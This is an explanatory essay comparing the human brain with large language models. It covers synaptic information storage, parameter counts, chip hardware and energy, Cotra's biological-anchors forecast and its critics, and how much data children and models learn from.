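Many popular comparisons use size instead of operations per second. A human brain has 100 trillion or more synapses and a large language model has a few trillion parameters, so by this measure the model is a few percent of a brain. The comparison makes some sense because learning adjusts both synapses and parameters, but it assumes that a synapse and a parameter hold about the same amount of information and do about the same amount of computation.

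### How much a synapse stores

Measuring the strengths of many synapses directly is very hard, so researchers measure their sizes instead. Many synapses sit on a spine, a tiny bulb that sticks out of the receiving neuron's dendrite, and the size of the spine's head closely tracks the synapse's strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for pairs of synapses that one axon makes onto the same dendrite. The two synapses in a pair have had the same history of activity on both sides, so any difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

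The team found ten such pairs in a block of rat hippocampus six micrometres across, and added seven from two other animals. The heads in each pair had nearly the same volume, typically varying by 8.3%, while volumes across all heads ranged over a factor of 60. At that precision, the range holds about 26 distinguishable sizes, each about 17% larger than the last (1.17^26 ≈ 60). Recording which of 26 sizes a synapse has takes log2(26), or about 4.7 bits.

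Seventeen pairs is a small sample. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues analysed the same rat tissue with a different statistical method and found 24 sizes, give or take five, and 4.1 to 4.59 bits. The result therefore holds under a different method, but it could still differ in other brains. In *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023), Karbowski and Urban gathered published measurements from several mammals, including humans, and got lower figures, mostly 2 to 3 bits from a spine's volume or surface area. At 2 to 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses would hold 25 to 59 terabytes. Moravec's guess of one byte per synapse was close, too high by only a factor of two to four.

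Computers usually keep a parameter in 8 or 16 bits, but much less of that ends up as knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites experiments in which language models stored about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. That is how much somebody could recover from a model's answers, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.7 bits that an observer with an electron microscope could read from a synapse. The comparable figure for a parameter is 8 or 16 bits. Nobody has measured how much knowledge could be recovered per synapse, and it could be well below 4.7 bits. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses a model of pattern storage in which, when the number of synapses is small, the information each one holds hardly depends on how many strengths it can take.

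Synapses also need a long time to reach this precision because they are so unreliable. If a synapse releases transmitter on only one spike in ten, Bartol and colleagues calculate that it must average over about 1,300 spikes to reduce the variation to 8.3%. At one spike a second, that takes about 22 minutes. A single spike therefore conveys little about the synapse's exact strength, whereas a parameter's full value enters every multiplication.

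However, a synapse's size doesn't capture all the information it stores. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a synapse also stores information in where it grows. If a synapse could have grown onto any of 1,000 neurons, its location holds up to log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. The location of a parameter in a dense layer holds no information, because each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Chemicals such as dopamine can also change how well synapses work without altering their visible structure, as Jain and Lichtman (2026) note in *From Pixels to Minds*.

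### How many synapses there are

Multiplying the cortex's 16 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each gives about 110 trillion synapses, and popular comparisons often use 100 to 150 trillion. Published numbers vary far more. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, lists counts from 30 to 138 billion neurons and from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. Multiplying the lowest counts gives 30 trillion synapses, and the highest give 4,000 trillion. The human brain samples that researchers have mapped in full detail are each about a cubic millimetre, a millionth of the brain, so every total is a large extrapolation.

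Neurons also differ widely in how many synapses they have. In the cerebellum, a granule cell receives only a handful of excitatory inputs, while a Purkinje cell can receive more than 100,000. Synapse counts per neuron also vary between species. In 2021 the University of Chicago reported that Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues had compared 107 macaque neurons with 81 mouse neurons from the same layers of the primary visual cortex. The macaque neurons had two to five times fewer synapses. The team then trained artificial networks under an energy budget and found that larger networks ended up with sparser connections, which suggests that big brains don't have enough energy to support as many synapses per neuron. Multiplying a mouse's synapses per neuron by the number of neurons in a human brain will therefore probably give too high a total.

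### One weight, many uses

Even with perfect counts, one synapse would not equal one parameter, because artificial networks can use the same parameter in many places. For example, many image networks slide a small filter across the whole picture. A three-by-three-pixel filter has nine weights for each input channel, and the network applies them at about 50,000 positions on a picture 224 pixels wide and high. A synapse is fixed in one place, so a brain would need 450,000 synapses to look for the same edge at 50,000 positions, and each group of nine would have to settle on roughly the same nine strengths. Counting one synapse as one parameter would make the brain's version 50,000 times larger, although it does the same job.

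Real networks reuse their parameters heavily. EfficientNet-B2, the image classifier that Carlsmith used, has about 9 million parameters. If it used each parameter once, at two operations each, classifying a picture would take about 18 million FLOP. It takes about a billion, so the network uses each parameter more than 50 times on average.

A language model applies the same weights to every token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A brain also reuses its synapses from one word to the next, but a language model can process thousands of tokens of a prompt at once, and one copy of its weights can serve many people at the same time.

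The brain may also store some weights more than once. The paired synapses that Bartol and colleagues measured connect the same two cells and have nearly the same strength, so in an artificial network one parameter could often replace both. Sharing and duplication both mean that a network could do a brain's work with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Dendrites and changing chemistry increase the number of parameters needed, and nobody knows how many parameters it takes, on average, to match one synapse.

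### How large the largest models are

When a developer releases a model's weights for download, anyone can count its parameters. The largest such model in Li's study is DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 and 3.5 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 in *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their main models, so Li estimates them from how well the models answer 1,400 questions about obscure facts, such as the founding year of a little-known university. Among 93 models of known size, scores rise by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Applying this trend to GPT-5.5 gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

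An earlier version of the same paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence checked this in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that Li's code had raised negative scores to zero, which made small models look better than they were and inflated the estimates for large ones. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. After correcting both problems they got 1.5 trillion, which they regard as evidence that the method is fragile, not as the model's true size. Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 questions. The estimates are still unreliable when a model often declines to answer. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the estimate for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes this to more frequent refusals.

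The largest reported parameter counts have the weakest support. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), reports that Elon Musk gave a figure of 6 trillion for Grok 5 in November 2025. In April 2026 Musk said that models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were both in training, but did not say which would become Grok 5. Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, reported a rumour that it had 10 trillion parameters. 钛媒体 estimates 8 trillion for Mythos 5, but the same article attributes this Anthropic model to OpenAI, so the estimate deserves little trust.

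| Model | Parameters | Basis | Share of 100–150 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Known from the released weights | 1.1–1.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 3.5 trillion | Press report | 2.3–3.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 3.5 trillion (1.1–11.2) | Li's estimate | 0.7–11% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) | Li's estimate | 1–15% |
| Grok 5 | 6 or 10 trillion | Musk's statements; unreleased | 4–10% |
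| Mythos 5 | 8 trillion | Rumour | 5–8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 trillion | Rumour | 7–10% |

Even if all the rumours are true, these models have at most about a tenth as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

### A chip beside a brain

Nvidia's Rubin chip entered volume production in 2026. Most of the chip figures below come from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), and the brain's memory and energy figures come from *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025).

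| Measure | Human brain | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough | 5 × 10^16 operations per second at 4-bit precision |
| Memory | 59–590 terabytes in synapses | 0.288 terabytes, the most in a survey of 170 chips |
| Memory bandwidth | roughly 6–600 terabytes per second | 22 terabytes per second |
| Switching speed | usually about one spike per second or fewer, at most several hundred | about a billion clock ticks per second |
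| Energy | 3.5–35 trillion synaptic events per joule | about 25 trillion operations per joule at peak |

The chip's arithmetic figure is the manufacturer's peak, and it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. By that figure, one chip has fifty times Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power but less than a hundredth of the brain's memory.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can fetch stored data. A brain has no exact equivalent, because each synapse stores its strength where it uses it. The figure in the table is the bandwidth a computer imitating the brain would need if it read 4.7 bits whenever a spike reached a synapse, which happens 10^13 to 10^15 times a second.

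Chips have to move data because their fastest memory takes up too much space to hold a large network's parameters. Each bit of this memory needs six transistors, so an H100, an older Nvidia chip, has only 50 megabytes in its main cache. It stores the parameters in 80 gigabytes of slower, denser memory next to the processor and reads them at up to 3.3 terabytes per second.

A single user therefore gets far less than the advertised speed from a dense network that is too big for the cache. To generate each token, the chip has to read every parameter, but it does only two operations with each one. At one byte per parameter, a Rubin chip can read 22 trillion parameters a second, which limits it to 4.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of its peak and well below 10^15.

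The usual remedy is batching, reading each parameter once and using it for many users' requests before fetching the next. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as (mb + k)/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for loading the parameters and m is the extra energy for each request. As b grows, each request's share of k shrinks, but every user waits longer for the next token. A brain runs efficiently with a batch of one. The computer in a car or robot also handles just one stream of observations, so it can't spread the loading energy over thousands of users.

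With batching, language models use less energy per word than people do. A person speaks about 200 words a minute on a brain that runs on 20 watts, which is 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp found that twelve language models running on Nvidia chips averaged less than that. But the brain's 20 watts also power vision, balance and the functions that keep the body alive.

The comparison of energy per operation is less settled. Olin-Ammentorp counts each spike at a synapse as one operation, which makes the best chips roughly as efficient as the brain. Sharma divides 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s by 20 watts, which gives the brain 50 to 5,000 trillion operations per joule. For chips, Sharma uses 1 trillion operations per joule, because real workloads lose so much energy to moving data, cooling and idle time. On Sharma's figures, the brain is still 50 to 5,000 times as efficient. Much of the disagreement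 is about how many operations to count for each spike at a synapse, which was also the least certain number in Carlsmith's estimate.

### Running a network with 100 trillion parameters

Suppose a dense network has 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in a low estimate of the brain's total, and each parameter takes up one byte. The network serves one user and must respond to its surroundings ten times a second.

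100 trillion × 1 byte = 100 terabytes of memory

100 terabytes × 10 per second = 1,000 terabytes read per second

100 trillion × 2 FLOP × 10 per second = 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s

One Rubin chip has enough arithmetic for this on paper, but storing the parameters and reading them fast enough takes many more. Reading takes 1,000 ÷ 22, or 46 chips. Storage takes 100 ÷ 0.288, or 348 chips, if each has as much memory as the largest in Olin-Ammentorp's survey. With H100s, reading takes 304 chips and storage takes 1,250.

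The time a pass takes also depends on how the 348 chips divide the work. If each held a few layers, only one chip would be reading at a time, and a single pass would take 100 ÷ 22, or about 4.5 seconds. To finish in a tenth of a second, at least 46 chips have to share the work on every layer and exchange results before the next layer starts, so the links between chips also matter. At full power, the 348 chips would draw 630 to 800 kilowatts, more than 30,000 times what a brain uses.

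Sparse activation greatly reduces the amount of data a network has to read from memory. Many large models consist partly of separate blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. *The LLM Parameter Lie (2026)* cites DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, or 5.5%. At the same ratio, the 100-trillion-parameter network would read 5.5 terabytes per pass and 55 terabytes per second, which three Rubin chips could deliver. It would still need 348 chips for storage, because any expert might be needed next. Storing each parameter in four bits would halve that to 174, if the network still worked well at that precision.

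The brain seems similarly sparse. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, only 1 to 10% of its synapses receive a spike in any tenth of a second.

### What a match says about ability

Language models got smaller for a while as they got better. According to Erdil, in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. If that growth had continued, models would soon have had nearly 10 trillion. Instead, GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, probably had around 200 billion. Judging ability by parameter count would therefore have wrongly suggested that models were getting worse.

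Parameter counts are a better guide to how much a model knows than to how well it reasons. Li cites a finding that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard benchmarks. But across 100 open models released from 2023 to 2026, Li found no clear improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size could recall. Unlike the size estimates, this result held up when Benjamin and Lawrence tested it in several ways. So a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would have room for a vast number of facts, but we could infer much less from its size about how well it could reason. We also couldn't tell from its size whether the brain's many synapses explain why people can learn from so little data.

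Hardware that falls short of the brain is more informative than hardware that matches it, because a computer that can't hold a network, or can't read it ten times a second, can't run it at that speed, however good the training was. But a smaller network may do the same job. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could be enough to run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models.

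## The computation needed to learn what a brain learns

A computer that can run a brain-sized network still needs a trained network to run. The brain offers a simple guess at how much computation the training takes. Carlsmith's central figure for matching a brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, and a person takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, to become a fully capable adult:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

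This lifetime estimate is only as accurate as the 10^15 FLOP/s it assumes. Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would put it between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

It also assumes that learning starts at birth. Counting evolution as training gives a much larger number. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, with nervous systems no more powerful on average than a nematode worm's. She estimated their total computation since the first neurons at about 10^41 FLOP. Over roughly 10^16 seconds, that is 10^4 FLOP/s per animal, which is plausible for a worm with 302 neurons.

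### From brains to a date

The two estimates are seventeen powers of ten apart. In a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Cotra tried to estimate where between them the answer lies and when transformative AI would therefore arrive. By transformative AI she meant a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report, divides her method into two questions: how much computation would it take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when could somebody afford it?

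Her lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied this by about 1,000 to get 10^27, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees. She then discounted the lowest values, since several companies could already have afforded that much computation and none had produced a transformative model. This moved the median to 10^28.

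The neural network anchors use the brain only to set the size of the model. Cotra assumed that the model would need about as many FLOP as a brain for each "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For text, that is three or four words. The usual ratio of parameters to operations in existing networks then gives the number of parameters, and scaling laws, which are trends measured on those networks, give the number of data points needed to train them. The last ingredient is the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, this is about a second. For learning to manage a long project, it could be months. The three quantities multiply:

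training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

For example, a model that uses 10^15 FLOP per subjective second, with a horizon of 32 subjective seconds per data point and 3 × 10^15 data points, would take about 10^32 FLOP to train. Nobody knew the right horizon, so Cotra used three ranges.

The genome anchor also assumes a model that runs at the brain's speed, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, less than a billion. It assumes a horizon of years, because a genome's effect on survival and reproduction shows only over an animal's life.

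| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
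| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Adding the weighted anchors gives one very wide probability distribution for the computation required.

To estimate when somebody could afford transformative AI, Cotra forecast how much computation the largest project could buy each year. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The probability that somebody can afford transformative AI by a given year is the share of her distribution of computation requirements that lies below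 what the largest project can buy. At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a billion dollars bought 10^26 FLOP, which is less than nearly all the requirements in the distribution. Her estimated probability reached 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

David Roodman, reviewing the draft in 2020, objected mainly to its "ecumenical" treatment of the anchors. In Bayesian reasoning, two bell curves for the same quantity combine into a single curve between them, closer to the more precise one. The draft instead took a weighted average, which keeps both peaks, so the evolution anchor's estimate of 10^41 still contributes to the result however implausible it looks beside the others.

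In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, mainly because she now required less of it. She reasoned that a model that could do most AI research would speed up everything else, even if it couldn't yet do the rest of science. She had previously thought that a transformative model must learn new skills quickly, which would require long-horizon training because each practice example would last as long as learning a skill. An AI that writes code for AI research could probably manage without that ability. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten.

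By March 2026, even Cotra's newest forecasts looked too cautious to her. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) recounts her January prediction that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. In February, a new model reached about 12 hours on this measure, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated before the end of the year, and neither this estimate nor her January prediction relied on reasoning about the brain.

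### Training runs pass the lifetime estimate

The largest training runs had passed 10^24 FLOP by 2022, when training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Multiple of the lifetime estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 10^23 | 0.1 |
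| PaLM | 2022 | about 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10^26 | under 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | nearly 1,000 |

The figure for Astra comes from the New York Times, cited in Parekh's *AI Loops 101* (2026). It is consistent with 第一财经's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), which says OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its largest training project so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining alone.

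The Claude figure surprised many people. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed it in December, on the day Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) came out. McCandlish said that it covers most of the year's models, including some that pushed the frontier, and that many used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

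Passing the lifetime estimate did not produce anything like an adult human mind. A few months after PaLM appeared, Cotra wrote that she had seen no evidence that a language model could learn a new skill over many rounds of practice. The assistants she had expected to write people's emails and do simple shopping hadn't caught on either. Four years later, with a few hundred times more computation, the results are impressive but uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer work, and took about 40 minutes per task.

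Raw FLOP counts understate progress in training because better algorithms achieve more with each operation. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, 10^24 FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as about 8 × 10^25 FLOP did in 2022. Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so at that rate Astra's training is equivalent to about 10^27 × 3^6, or 7 × 10^29 FLOP, in her terms. That is well above the median of her lifetime anchor but less than a hundredth of the next anchor.

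### Why the forecast came out late

The threefold figure is also the main reason Cotra's date now looks wrong. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviews John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecast with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra expected effective computation, which combines the amount of hardware with the quality of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of spending and prices were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year and they improved by about 200%.

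Cotra based that number largely on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a narrow benchmark to be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

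Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11 years at 10.7-fold, so the date moves from 2041 to 2031. Cotra's own date was later still because she expected growth to slow later. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, with a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it, he got 2030.

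Some critics noticed this weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two trends, chiefly Moore's law, and added briefly that the algorithmic forecast was shaky too. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra had entered these growth rates as single numbers, which made her results look more certain than they were.

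The record since 2020 therefore supports Cotra's premise that more effective computation would keep producing better models at a fairly steady rate, but it gives much less support to the anchors. Alexander calculates that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Like Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates, the forecast changed little with errors in the biology but a lot with the growth rate. Forecasters have since found better measures. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that uses the length of the software tasks AI can already complete to estimate the effective computation needed to automate coding.

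### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AIs use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. Similarly, the fact that the brain runs on 20 watts doesn't imply that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He objected to estimates based on evolution for the same reason, since the number of operations evolution used depends on how inefficient blind variation is as a search method. He expected researchers to find a different way to build AI before they had scaled the current method up to Cotra's totals.

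Chess is good evidence for his main point. A network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play better than any person, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. An estimate of the computation needed for chess based on grandmasters' brains would have been far too high.

Cotra's defenders reply that training one giant model with 2020 methods is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, so her number was never meant to be the minimum. They treat the date when such training becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound", since a cleverer method would only bring it forward. Yudkowsky granted that this was partly right, but he thought the bound was too loose to be much help in predicting when AI would arrive.

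Others think Yudkowsky underrates hardware. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) quotes his guess that a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level intelligence for a 286, a computer chip from 1982. But handling live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is already more than a 286 can do. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* similarly argues that programmers reached the limits of the old Atari consoles long ago, and that no clever programming will make one run a modern game engine.

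According to Alexander, Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a new method, since none had appeared by early 2026 and scaled-up deep learning had improved measurably. But Alexander says he was right that the 2050s were too late a date. Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find something better, and deep learning does seem to be succeeding quickly.

### A human-level AI on a gaming computer

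Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, takes the brain much more seriously than Yudkowsky does and arrives at a far lower number than Cotra. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a single gaming graphics card, or something close to it, will be enough to train a human-level AI as well as run it at human speed. He expects this AI to come from somebody discovering how the cortex learns, not from language models. He expects a program that learns in the same way to need a thousandth of the training computation that the language models of 2022 needed.

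He thinks the cortex is a fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, so the algorithm can't be very complicated. Human brains also changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people used the same design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors had been selected for.

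He estimates the computing power needed to run such an AI using Carlsmith's method with the lower inputs. With 10^14 synapses, at most one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, he gets 10^14 FLOP/s as a cautious upper limit. An RTX 4090, the top gaming card of early 2023, can do 8.3 × 10^13. He suspects the real requirement is perhaps a hundred times lower, since running the brain's algorithm directly should take much less computation than simulating the neurons that run it. He compares this to the Super Nintendo, which ran at about 3 megahertz. Computers running at 25 megahertz could play its games well enough with some patches, but copying the console perfectly took 3 gigahertz.

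In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes rejects the factor of 1,000 in Cotra's lifetime anchor as double counting. Simulating a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s might take 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times what the brain uses, so the estimate already includes the inefficiency of human-made machines before it is multiplied by 1,000.

In his view, training adds surprisingly little computation. Raising a child into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work, whereas by one estimate the same ratio for AI is several hundred million. But 20 years at 10^14 FLOP/s is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which a single 4090 would take 24 years to perform. The claim about training on one card therefore depends on the extra savings he expects from a direct implementation. If PaLM is representative of 2022 language models, a thousandth of its training compute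 is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or about a year on one card at full speed.

Memory is the weakest part of the hardware argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on a gaming GPU. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which is more than the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the computer. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory, and that compressing the brain's knowledge would increase the computation needed to use it. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 stores its knowledge very compactly and still seems to need less computation per thought than the brain.

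A reader of the same essay commented that the brain's operations are sparse, which makes them a poor fit for a GPU. If each of 10^14 spikes a second reaches a different synapse, and looking up its strength takes one byte, the GPU has to fetch 10^14 bytes a second. A 4090 can fetch about 10^12. Byrnes answers that the brain stores the same fact at many synapses because each synapse also has to do a calculation, while a computer needs only one copy. That may be right, but he admits he has a clear explanation only for the visual cortex, where many patches learn to detect the same edges.

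A more general objection is that if such an efficient method existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare, but cites wheels on suitcases as an obvious improvement that took far too long. His argument from the genome doesn't help much here, because it only limits the length of the description of the brain's algorithm. A short description can still be very hard to find, and evolution may have needed something like 10^41 FLOP to find this one. By his own account, decades of work on the cortex have produced dozens of theories that contradict each other.

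Byrnes thinks people learn with less computation than neural networks, and the essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, finds it increasingly plausible that they need less total computation as well as less data. The success of language models since 2020 doesn't refute either of them, because Byrnes is talking about an algorithm that nobody has. Byrnes says language models will never found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, and none of the results OpenAI published for Astra comes close to that.

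His number is also less outlandish than it sounds. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a little under ten years, without any discovery about the cortex. The resulting model would only match what today's models can do.

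## How much data people and AI systems learn from

The largest training runs use roughly a thousand times the computation in the lifetime estimate for one person, and a hundred thousand or more times as much language. Many researchers take this gap in data as the best evidence that people learn in some way current AI systems don't. Others think most of the gap comes from comparing an experienced person with a network that starts from random numbers.

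### Counting words

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated rough upper and lower bounds on how much language a person takes in. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and a little over 200 million by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year and could reach 400 million by age 20. A child may hear only 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by age 20, if adults talk much less to each other and to the child. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates about 200 million words by adulthood, assuming 2,000 words per waking hour.

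Frank compared these totals with GPT-3's 500 billion tokens and found a gap of three to five powers of ten. Training sets have grown a lot since then. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, which is roughly 30 trillion words:

30 trillion words ÷ 200 million words = 150,000

With Frank's upper and lower bounds, the gap ranges from 75,000-fold to a million-fold. Papers still often give a smaller one. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts it at 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) repeats that figure, but it also cites Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and the 100 million words a 13-year-old may have heard, which differ by a factor of 150,000.

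The ratio of model to human training data overstates how poorly models learn, because some of the data goes into knowledge and skills that no person has. Models end up knowing far more than any one person, and they also learn to predict the next token, which people do very badly. A fairer test is to train a model on only as much text as a child gets and see what it can do.

### Models raised on a child's share of text

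BabyLM is a yearly contest for language models trained on limited amounts of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with a track for models trained on under 100 million words, a track for under 10 million, and a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. In the 2025 round, the standard 100-million-word collection included 29 million words of speech to children, along with film subtitles, children's books and articles from the simplified English Wikipedia.

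The models do best on grammar. A test called BLiMP uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measures how often a model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this test. On GLUE, a set of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, every entry did worse than both Llama and people.

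World knowledge is much harder than grammar to learn from so little text. A test called EWoK asks a model to match two situations with two statements, and guessing scores 50%. In the 2025 round, every entry that Charpentier and colleagues plotted scored below 60%. By contrast, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best English grammar score of 80.75% in the 2026 multilingual track, from about 100 million words. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) reports that a 360-million-parameter model trained on 10 million words scored 69.6% on grammar and 50.4%, about chance, on world knowledge.

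The amount of language a child encounters is enough to learn a good deal of grammar but teaches almost nothing about the world. Children know plenty about the world, so they must learn it from something other than words.

Small models also fail to learn from their prompts. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to replace some of the contest's tests, which require extra training, with plain instructions and examples, but gave up because the models couldn't reliably learn a task that way. They cite research which found that the necessary circuits, called induction heads, develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The contest allows at most ten passes over 100 million words (about 130 million tokens), for a total of 1.3 billion tokens. Frank observes that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

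Frank offers three explanations for the difference, which could all be partly right. Evolution may have prepared the brain for the world, the senses may supply most of what a child learns, and conversation may teach better than text does. The BabyLM contest provides weak evidence against the third explanation. In 2025 the organisers added a track where a larger model acts as a teacher, correcting or scoring what the small model writes, and scores there were generally lower than in the 100-million-word text track. The evidence is weak because a program that grades stories is a poor substitute for a parent who points at a dog and says "dog". The most popular idea in the contest was to put the training text into a helpful order, but the best entries changed the network or its training objective instead.

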